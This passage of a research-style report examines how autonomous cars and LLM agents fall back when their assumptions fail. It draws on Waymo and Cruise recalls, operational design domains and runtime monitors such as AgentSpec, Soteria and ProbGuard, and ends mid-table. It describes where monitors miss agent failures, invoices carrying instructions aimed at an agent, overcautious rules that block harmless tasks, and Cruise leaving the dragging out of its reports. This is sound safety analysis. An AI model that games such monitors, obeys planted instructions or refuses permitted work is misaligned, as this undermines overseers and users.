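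The update is sensible for power cuts, and some outside opinion supports it. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars' performance and argued that giving them more authority could have resolved the jams. But the update removes a human check in the conditions where a car is most likely to meet something odd, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It also does little to help if something other than a power cut confuses every car at once.

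Smith also applies his argument about which stops should count to cars waiting for advice. He considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition, but arguably only Level 3 if it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not.

The bank's new "pending" reply is a common cause for the invoice agent, because every company whose agent uses that bank will receive it on the same Friday afternoon. If every agent correctly follows its procedure by halting and telling its clerk to phone the bank, the line will be too busy to help any of them. A developer who tests one agent at a time won't find this problem.

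### Cars that saw the hazard and drove on

In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars kept going when they should have stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the regulator NHTSA, describes how, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

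Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 affected vehicles. According to the filing, a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. The sensors had therefore at least partly detected the hazard. The failure was in how the car responded to the warning, because slowing down, though adequate for a puddle, does not keep a car out of a flood.

The company's interim remedy did not change that link. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. Narrowing the operating conditions is quick and probably the right first step, but it depends on forecasts and maps to identify the dangerous roads, so a car may still drive into an unexpected flood.

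NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two different failures behind the construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. On six occasions in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned motorway works without recognising them. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered motorway lanes with active construction.

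According to the filing, the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone designing a fallback, because a better detector would not fix it. A car may have all the information it needs to tell that it is leaving its permitted conditions, and still drive on because its planning gives more weight to another danger.

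The software remedy addresses both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, raising their priority over other hazards, and slowing the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that does enter one. The company began returning to motorways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the defect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from its motorways.

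The invoice agent could repeat both mistakes. Its software might record "pending" as an unfamiliar reply but only wait an extra minute between orders, the equivalent of slowing down for the flood. Or its instructions might put so much weight on avoiding late fees that it pays the rest of the batch despite the warning. In either case, the log would show that the monitor had worked, and a test of the monitor alone would pass. The developers therefore also have to check that the payments stop.

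### Cars that waited until their batteries ran out

On 4 July 2026, large crowds gathered in the north of San Francisco to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Afterwards, dozens of Waymos sat in a traffic jam in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo's staff and the city's emergency services took several hours to reach and clear the cars, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

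Nobody has published an engineering account of that night. Waymo said extreme congestion disrupted "several" of its vehicles, while one witness counted about 20 stuck cars. The number with flat batteries is unknown. Many people nearby lost phone service, so some cars may have been unable to connect to remote assistants. Koopman also told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

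The flat batteries show a limit that the December blackout did not. A stopped car cannot wait indefinitely, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning use energy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car enters the jam with 10 kilowatt-hours in its battery, needs 4 to reach a charger, and uses 2 for every hour it stands. The battery will be empty after five hours, but after three the car can no longer reach the charger, and somebody will have to fetch it even if the road clears. To get home by itself, it has to leave, park or call for help within three hours.

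A car that stops for a recoverable fault may therefore end up needing a tow truck because nobody came in time. A stopped car can also make the original problem worse. According to KQED, Lurie wrote to the state that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill, and the city's shuttle buses were among the vehicles caught in it. Each stalled car made the cars behind it wait longer and use more of their charge.

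Lurie asked for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach, in which Waymo would have to show that it can keep people moving and respond to breakdowns as they occur. According to Barmann, the company replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl, World Cup matches and other big events. A fleet may cope with many large crowds and still fail at one where the bridge is closed and the phones don't work, so a demonstration would have to include that combination to be of much use. The mayor has little power to require such a demonstration, because state agencies regulate the cars.

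A waiting agent also relies on resources that can run out, although they are less visible than a battery. The invoice agent's bank login, for example, may expire after an hour. The agent can then no longer look up what happened to the nineteenth order, and a clerk who arrives on Monday has less information than one who came at once. It would be better for the agent to collect the status of every uncertain payment as soon as it halts, while it still has access.

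### What the record leaves out

Failed fallbacks become public because they block streets or injure people. When a car detects fog, pulls into a side street and leaves ten minutes later, no news outlet covers it and usually no one files a report. The cases above therefore show how fallbacks fail but not how often.

Cruise confirmed in November 2023 that its cars called on remote staff about once every four to five miles, CNBC reported. That figure does not show how often the help came too late, or how often a car had to fall back. When the California Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo about the blackout in January 2026, the company gave neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Without the number of stalls, the 7,000 successful crossings are hard to interpret, since 70 stalled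 cars would mean about one for every 100 crossings and 700 would mean one for every ten.

The gap exists partly because of how the state licensed the service. In 2023, San Francisco's transport and planning agencies (SFMTA, SFCTA and the Planning Department) objected that Waymo's new permit did not require it to report incidents in which its cars blocked the street.

Total rides are a poor measure of how well the fallback works, because most rides never need it. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was on pace for more than 14 million rides in 2025, which suggests that serious failures are rare per ride. To judge the fallback, we would need to know how often a car left its permitted conditions and what share of those occasions ended well. Even the company may not know this, since a car that fails to recognise a construction zone doesn't record that it has left its permitted conditions.

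The NHTSA file on Cruise draws on 2,759 reports that Cruise identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to behaviour after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five a collision with a pedestrian, and three an injury. These figures provide a denominator only for conflicts with pedestrians, and Cruise chose the reports. The injury count is also hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's report, which says the October crash caused the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, so the two sources probably count different things.

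Official reports can also omit a failed fallback even when the crash is well known. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, yet the company left it out of the "1-Day" and "10-Day" reports it filed with NHTSA on 3 and 11 October. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the pull-over. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report, on 2 November. Until then, the federal filings showed a collision with a pedestrian but gave no sign that the fallback had injured her further.

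## Can the validated conditions of a general-purpose agent be written down?

Developers probably can't list every situation a general-purpose agent could encounter, though they can limit what it is allowed to do. For an agent with one fixed job, they can write down most of the conditions that matter, and ordinary software can check many of them.

### How engineers specify a driving domain

The operating conditions for an automated driving system can fit in a short list. The California DMV (2023) allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell its Drive Pilot system for use only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in five named regions and on Interstate 15 towards Nevada. The permit excludes city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A driver could check most of these conditions by looking out of the window. The permit also excludes any weather "determined to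 impact performance" of the system, which is vaguer.

Engineers need more detail than that. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the ISO 34503 standard sorts a domain's attributes into scenery (such as roads and regions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns this scheme into a template that software can read. Users must state whether traffic keeps left or right, because the template has no default for that. Lane width has a default, and any other value must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. A program can therefore reject an incomplete or impossible domain before anyone tests a car in it.

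Even in driving, no such list is complete. ASAM, a standards body for automotive development tools, concedes this in a concept paper for OpenODD, its format for writing domains. ASAM settles for a weaker kind of completeness, in which engineers take an agreed list of attributes and state which values of each attribute are inside the domain. It has since published the format as a standard (ASAM, 2025).

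OpenODD also makes people writing a definition decide whether anything they leave out is outside the domain (restrictive) or inside it (permissive). They can choose one mode for the whole domain or set it for each attribute, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025).

### What would replace road and weather

The existing attribute lists don't transfer well to other kinds of system. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) needed an operational design domain for an aerial drone, found that the literature dealt mostly with road vehicles, and built a wider list for land and air in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*. Attributes such as weather don't apply to an agent that works through software, so its developers have to replace nearly the whole list.

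Seven attributes would cover a good deal of what matters for an agent:

- the types of task it may take on, which correspond roughly to road types
- its tools and their versions
- the data sources it reads
- its permissions
- the sums at stake
- the length of a run, since agents can lose track of the real state of things in long tasks
- the availability of a supervisor

Several of these conditions, such as a bank's interface or the language model itself, can change overnight without anyone at the company deciding to change them, whereas roads rarely change so suddenly.

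In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf's list has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors go through every category, even where they expect no danger, and score each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. The people category distinguishes nine "human in the loop" roles, because a vague role hides the risk of relying on that person.

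Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general model without a specified domain is "intractable" because it has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

This scheme is more useful to assessors before deployment than to software during a run. For example, the invoice agent is still within "finance and economics", one of Khlaaf's fields of application, when the bank starts to reply "pending". A monitor needs narrower conditions, closer to the seven above.

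### A certified set of world states

Bensalem and colleagues propose a domain that software would consult while the agent works. W is the set of all world states the agent could reach, and the domain is the subset of W in which the agent is certified to act. Each state has five dimensions. The entries below for the invoice agent are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers for a robot | The invoice agent |
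|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles, movement | Little or nothing |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | Ledger and supplier file readable and up to date |
| Contextual | Time of day, crowding, access restrictions | Working hours, outside the year-end closing of the books |
| Governance | Who may authorise what, and where | Approved invoices, up to 5,000 euros |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | No access to salary records |

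The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow driving practice. Bensalem and colleagues added governance and social norms because an agent usually works inside an institution. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

During a run, the monitor estimates the current state and returns a yes-or-no verdict. The same estimate must always produce the same verdict so that an auditor can replay the decision. The verdict can still be wrong. If every account number in the supplier file has shifted down a row and the monitor classifies the file as normal, it will approve the payments every time.

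Within the domain, the agent's freedom can still vary. Bensalem and colleagues call this freedom the autonomy envelope and write it as

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

where ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H how far the agent may go before a checkpoint. On an ordinary day, the invoice agent might pay without asking (L), using its tools for reading invoices, sending orders and updating the ledger (Π), with a checkpoint after every ten invoices (H). When conditions worsen, the software shrinks the envelope, for instance by removing the tool that sends orders.

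The layer that checks the state of the world returns one of three states: nominal, degraded or minimal risk condition (MRC). It returns MRC when the agent leaves its domain or suffers a critical failure. If two layers set different limits, the tighter one applies, so an agent with a company limit of 5,000 euros and a temporary limit of 3,000 may pay at most 3,000.

### Does safety require three separate layers?

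Bensalem and colleagues claim that a safe design needs at least three independently certified layers. They set three requirements for when to check the plan, the state of the world and the execution. Authorisation must come before any action, they say, because physical actions generally can't be undone in time. They argue that merging two layers either violates a requirement or produces a component that still performs the checks one after another, and so still contains the separate layers.

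That last step makes the claim very hard to refute, because a single program that compares an invoice with company policy, then reads the supplier file, then watches the bank's reply would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. The claim then amounts to advice to keep the checks separate so that an assessor can measure how often each one fails. Their bound on the overall probability of safe operation also depends on that separation. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that a single well-built component is unsafe.

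The argument also fits robots better than software. In the care robot example, the innermost layer continuously limits force and prevents collisions while the arm is moving. The invoice agent acts in separate steps, and its software could re-read the supplier's record in the same operation that sends the payment. Merging the checks would then be safer than separating them, since the record might change between an early check and the payment. The case for authorising everything in advance is also weaker. Advance authorisation makes sense for a bank transfer, but an unsent draft order is easy to delete.

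The design is a proposal and has not been tested on working agents. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not guarantee usefulness, since a layer that blocked every action would pass.

### Learning the domain from records

If experts can't write the domain down, perhaps software can infer it from past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, present a method for this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Each recorded situation becomes a point x_i with one coordinate for each measured quantity, such as altitude or speed. A new situation x gets a score for its closeness to each recorded point:

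α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

The score is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets how quickly it falls, and the method makes it fall faster around isolated points, where there is less evidence. A second formula combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A situation that scores 0.6 against one point, 0.5 against another and close to 0 against the rest gets a total of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-out records. If engineers know of situations outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby scores until those situations fall below a chosen limit.

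Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true domains they already knew. They used about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical part and 386,000 for the horizontal part, and tested the method on a million new states for each. When the method placed a state inside the domain, it was right more than 99% of the time. But at the calibrated threshold, it identified only 59% of the valid states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part.

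The threshold was set to exclude at most 10% of valid states. That limit holds only for new states that resemble the recorded ones, but half of the test states came from the whole permitted range, much of which the records did not cover. An agent that relied on such a domain would rarely conclude wrongly that it was inside, but it would often stop unnecessarily.

Giving the method examples from outside the domain greatly reduced its false acceptances. In a separate test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical system's domain. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the points in that region, but only 0.55% when it was given the region's points as counterexamples. A simpler method, which draws the smallest convex shape around all the recorded points, accepted 55%.

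The inferred domain shows where records are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If the invoice agent had paid a fraudulent supplier every month for a year, those payments would be well inside its domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't tested what happens when conditions drift after the records end. The method also needs numerical data. Amounts, times and run lengths would suit it, but there is no obvious way to represent the text of an invoice as numbers.

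Recovering written rules from examples has proved difficult too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon University, considers doing this for 20 sets of agent tests that lacked checkable rules, but abandons the idea because the expected answers often conflicted. In one set, a sales assistant was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a customer lead was qualified, but to answer an almost identical question in another task.

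### A one-page domain for the invoice agent

The domain below includes the agent's existing limits and some invented ones. "Software" means that ordinary code can check the condition directly, and "estimate" means that a monitor can only judge how likely the condition is to hold.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Check during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay approved invoices in euros; no refunds, advances or new suppliers | Software |
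| Amount | Up to 5,000 euros per invoice and 60,000 per day | Software |
| Time | Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 17:00 | Software |
| Permissions | Read invoices and the supplier file, send orders, update the ledger | Software |
| Versions | Same language model, instructions and bank interface as in the tests | Software, if the providers report changes |
| Bank replies | "Accepted" or "rejected" | Software |
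| Length of run | Up to 50 invoices, with a checkpoint after every 10 | Software |
| Account number | Same as in the last correct payment to that supplier | Software |
| Supervisor's presence | The clerk has responded within the last 30 minutes | Software |
| Invoice text | Resembles the tested invoices; contains no instructions aimed at the agent | Estimate |
| Duplicates | Nothing that the company has already paid for under another invoice number | Estimate |
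| Supervisor's attention | The clerk reads a request before answering it | Estimate |
| Delivery | The goods really arrived | Nobody |
| Approval | The manager who approved the invoice was honest and not deceived | Nobody |
| Tests | The test invoices were typical of those still to come | Nobody |
| Anything not listed | Outside: send no order and ask the clerk | Software for a new value, nobody for a condition that the authors never thought of |

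Some rows are useful and take little effort. With the daily limit, one full run could lose at most 60,000 euros instead of 250,000. The account-number row would have caught the slipped supplier file, although it also sends the clerk every supplier that has only changed banks.

Software can check nine of the fifteen named conditions, but the conditions don't all carry the same risk. One dishonest approval could cost more than a month of odd bank replies. The company must handle the "nobody" rows at another time, for instance by counting stock in the warehouse, auditing approvals, or comparing the first month's invoices with the test set. The "estimate" rows need a monitor that can tolerate uncertainty.

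### If the inputs are too open to list

The invoice agent's conditions are easier to write down than those of a general-purpose agent, which may receive any request, open any web page and read any file. The main objection to all of these schemes is that no list can cover everything such an agent will encounter. Driving has a precedent for this problem but no solution, since ISO 34503 does not require a domain to be defined for a Level 5 vehicle, which can drive anywhere, because the vehicle's domain is unlimited.

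Existing tests for agents support the objection. The Carnegie Mellon review covered 80 sets of safety and security tests. Of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents, none included checkable rules for the agent's behaviour as a whole, compared with five of the 25 for agents with a fixed field of work. Most sets included no rules and relied on the agent's common sense. This is weaker evidence about whether such rules could be written, because test designers may not have tried.

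A deeper difficulty is also measuring how far an agent has moved from its validated conditions. Engineers can measure how far 70 km/h is from 60, but two sentences that look almost the same may mean very different things. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift, but they admit that nobody has a suitable measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle.

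Still, the objection is based on a stricter standard than automated driving meets. Drive Pilot's domain sets a few boundaries that someone can check, and the manufacturer has to show that the car can handle whatever it meets inside them, including hazards the domain doesn't mention, such as deer or ladders that fall off lorries. Developers of agents can do something similar in three ways.

Khlaaf proposes **validating each deployment instead of the model**. A company would assess a particular agent paying particular invoices through a particular bank, and make no claim about anything else. Every use would then need a separate assessment. Ten uses and four model updates a year would mean forty assessments if every update required reassessment, and Bensalem and colleagues do expect developers to measure failure rates again whenever the model changes. Large firms may manage this for their main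 processes, but it doesn't suit an assistant whose users think of new tasks every day.

Developers can also **limit an agent's actions instead of its inputs**. For example, code can refuse any payment above 5,000 euros, whatever the invoice contains. The Carnegie Mellon team examined 126 rules for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, nearly all through simple checks. When the rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents running on the older models GPT-4o and GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. With the checks in place, they could not break those rules and completed at least as many tasks. The team thinks a refusal with a clear reason helps the agent find a permitted way to do the task.

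This approach works best when the tools are narrow. In the medical tests, the researchers replaced two general-purpose web request tools with eight specific ones. Before they added any checks, the share of ordinary tasks with a violation fell from 39% to 23%, and the success rate also fell, from 64% to 59%. After they added the checks, the success rate rose to 67%. A general-purpose agent with a command line has no such short list of actions, because one command can do almost anything. Writing the rules also takes expert knowledge. The researchers left out ten enforceable medical rules because they had no expert to supply details such as the right dosage units.

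Limiting an agent's actions reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent it. A payment of 4,000 euros to the wrong company breaks no rule about amounts. Rules that depend on judgement also lose some of their meaning when developers turn them into code. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it. The researchers suggest a version that code could enforce, which blocks the offer until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would not be offered any.

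The remaining option is to **treat anything unlisted as outside the domain**, as in a restrictive driving domain. This handles "pending" well, since the bank's replies form a short list and a new one stands out. It doesn't help with an attribute that nobody thought to list. If the domain has no entry for re-imports of the supplier file, the agent carries on when one happens.

The other problem is false alarms, which become more likely as tasks get longer. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of involving something harmless but unlisted. A task of 30 steps then has a 45% chance of stopping at least once (1 − 0.98³⁰). The invoice agent can pass an occasional invoice to the clerk, but few people would keep using a general-purpose assistant that stopped in almost half its tasks.

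OpenODD lets developers set the mode separately for each attribute, which looks like the best compromise for a general-purpose agent. They could be restrictive about tools that pay, delete or send, and permissive about what the agent reads. Even then, the agent could misread a web page and misuse a permitted tool.

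## How can a monitor tell that an assumption has failed?

A monitor detects a failed assumption most reliably when a developer has written that assumption as a rule that ordinary software can check. Statistical monitors and reviewing models can catch some failures that no rule covers, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they missed many and raised many false alarms. When failures are rare, even a good monitor's alarms are mostly false, so developers have to decide how much disruption a false alarm may cause.

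### Rules on tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for writing such rules. A rule has three parts:

r = (η, P, E)

Here η is the event that triggers the rule, P is a set of yes-or-no conditions, and E is the response. The event can be a change in the agent's surroundings, an action the agent is about to take, or the end of the task. When the event occurs, the software evaluates each condition p on the user's request u and the run so far, τ. The rule applies only if every p(u, τ) is true. The response may be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

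For the invoice agent, the event could be a payment order about to go out, and the condition could be that its account number differs from the one in the last correct payment to that supplier. The response would be to ask the clerk.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a programming agent, a simulated household robot and driving software. The programming agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for, so the rules caught 333 of the remaining 364, or 91%. Most of the misses were programs that could leak secrets indirectly. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, about one in six, although every instruction was meant to be risky.

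The robot stopped carrying out hazardous tasks altogether, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The driving software obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model did less well. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples, and one banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. For the robot, the researchers report that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but they also give 95.56% as the precision and 71% as the recall, so it is unclear how many hazards got through.

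Rules are most useful when a tool carries out any well-formed call, including a forbidden one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline agent with such tools. In 78% of its failures, the booking database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. Four checks that ran before each change raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, and from 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2. Extra checks brought no gain in a retail test whose tools already refused forbidden calls.

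The individual checks varied widely in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while an audit of a baggage check found that only two of its 42 blocks were correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also measured similar checks on the same family of customer-service tests and found no significant effect. A developer can't assume that a rule helps just because it gives the same verdict every time.

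Checks on single calls can miss harm that comes from a series of ordinary steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by checking the whole sequence against a rule. For example, two payments of 4,000 euros may each be fine alone, but not if both settle the same invoice.

An assumption can also fail after the call has gone out, when the reply breaks it, as "pending" does. To catch this, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract that sets conditions on its inputs and outputs. If a reply breaks the contract, the software aborts the run, because its description of the tool is evidently wrong. With a contract that allows only "accepted" and "rejected", the software would stop the invoice agent at the first "pending".

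In tests on 207 tasks with four models, no run under Soteria broke a rule, while violations occurred under AgentSpec and three other set-ups. This is partly to be expected, because Soteria blocks exactly what its own rules define as a violation. He et al. also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Still, writing rules is manageable for an agent with a fixed job. Their rules took a few hours to write for each set of tests, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the enforceable part of three customer-service policies with 45 rules for 43 tools.

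### An unfamiliar input need not break an assumption

If nobody has written a rule, a monitor can compare each input with recorded examples and flag inputs that look different. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether an assumption has failed.

| | The assumptions hold | An assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A normal invoice from a known supplier | A normal invoice, but the account numbers in the supplier file have slipped |
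| **Unfamiliar input** | A known supplier redesigns its invoices | The bank replies "pending" |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign, which is both unfamiliar and outside the car's design domain. Cases where only one of these is true cause more trouble. A redesigned invoice triggers a needless alarm, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) warns that detectors can raise many such alarms for changed inputs that a robust system should handle. The slipped file triggers no alarm, because every account number in it is real and has appeared before. Bensalem and colleagues make the same objection to existing detectors, which don't establish whether conditions still permit the agent to act.

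It is also unclear what "unfamiliar" should be measured against for language models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that developers train these models on so much of the web that the boundary of their training data is blurry. Their training text probably includes thousands of "pending" payments. The reply is new only relative to the company's tests, so those tests are the better reference.

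### Comparing a run with earlier runs

A monitor can also score a whole run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares several ways to do this on 660 airline and retail runs, mostly ones in which the agent gave up early without an error message. It rates each detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

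| What the detector looks at | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's internal state from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Verdict of a second language model | 0.433 |

The best detector reads the model's activations, the values computed inside the network, just before each action. It measures how many standard deviations they are from their average in successful runs, and scores the whole run by its most unusual step. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see the activations. It can still count the steps in a run, and the margins of error are wide enough that this may work nearly as well.

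These results come from a small open model that failed in 596 of the 660 runs, so they may not carry over to a strong agent that rarely fails. The detectors can also be fragile. In an earlier batch of runs, the wording detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers changed the model that played the customer. The reference also stops working when the agent changes, so every model update requires a new set of successful runs.

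Repetition checks suit agents that get stuck, but they miss an agent that quietly stops, because it may not repeat anything. *TrajAD* (2026) adds that some redundant actions look plausible one at a time, and that general-purpose models struggle to spot runs that contain them. For the invoice agent, a simple rule against two orders with the same invoice number catches most of what a repetition check needs to catch.

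Checks for drift can detect changes that rules on single calls miss. Suppose the bank normally rejects 2% of orders, and today it rejects five of the first twenty. "Rejected" is a tested reply, so it doesn't trigger any rule on single calls. But if rejections were independent and still occurred at the 2% rate, fewer than one in 20,000 batches of twenty would have five or more. Something has changed, although the monitor can't identify the cause.

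### Asking the model how sure it is

The agent's stated confidence is an easier signal to obtain. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long web-research and expert-question tasks. The final rating separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the tasks, no signal they tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.60.

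The proposed explanation is that research agents keep changing direction, so low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about its eventual answer. The halfway score was more useful (0.66 to 0.78) in command-line tasks, where early actions have lasting effects and agents change course less.

The models were far too confident. Halfway through the research tasks, their average confidence was 77%, but they went on to succeed 31% of the time. A monitor that predicted failure whenever confidence was below 90% would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of its alarms would have been right. Since 62% of the runs failed, this would have been little better than flagging every run.

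*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that uncertainty estimates from an agent's own responses don't consistently beat a simple baseline. Training can help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recorded runs from simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping, the AUROC of its step-by-step confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

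A signal that comes at the end of a run is good enough for a research agent, which has only read things and can start again, but by then the invoice agent has made forty payments. The model's confidence also depends on its input, and nothing in a slipped supplier file would lower it.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an invoice contains instructions aimed at the agent, but the measured results so far are disappointing. In the comparison by Naagarajan and Streif, the reviewer called 99% of the runs failures. Its underlying probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance, partly because success depended on the final state of the database, while the reviewer judged from the run's text. They also cite a separate study of five reviewing models and five ways of prompting them, in which no combination exceeded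 an AUROC of 0.65.

He and colleagues tested a reviewer that judged each action before the agent took it. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as both agent and reviewer, the agent committed 11 violations on airline tasks, the same number as without a reviewer. On file and document tasks, the reviewer reduced violations from 34 to 23. Much stronger models, both proprietary and open, have been released since and may review better.

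A stronger reviewer still can't detect an error if its inputs contain no evidence of it. If it reads the same faulty supplier file as the agent, it will approve the same wrong payments. Access to an independent record, such as last month's bank statement, would probably help the invoice agent's reviewer more than a better model would.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system earlier called Pro2Guard, estimate how likely a run is to end badly from where it stands now. Developers first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination is a state. The software then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs:

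P(s_j | s_i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves out of i, and k_i is the number of states that could follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible but unrecorded move from getting a probability of zero. (The driving tests used the plain frequencies.) The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. During a run, the monitor calculates P_safe, the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and raises an alarm when P_safe falls below a threshold θ.

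Take the invoice agent, with invented probabilities. While all its orders are confirmed, each step has a 2% chance of leaving an order unconfirmed and a 5% chance of finishing the batch. From the unconfirmed state, there is a 70% chance that the confirmation arrives, a 20% chance that nothing changes, and a 10% chance that the agent sends the order again and pays twice. If a and b are the chances of ever paying twice from the confirmed and the unconfirmed state, then

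a = 0.93a + 0.02b
b = 0.70a + 0.20b + 0.10

which gives a ≈ 0.05 and b ≈ 0.17. P_safe is therefore about 95% while everything is confirmed and 83% while an order is outstanding. With θ = 0.9, the alarm comes when the order becomes unconfirmed, before the agent can send it again.

ProbGuard tested its monitor on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, with 30 recorded runs for each, and on safe drives to count false alarms. The monitor gave some warning in all seven scenarios.

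| Threshold θ | Average warning, shortest to longest scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
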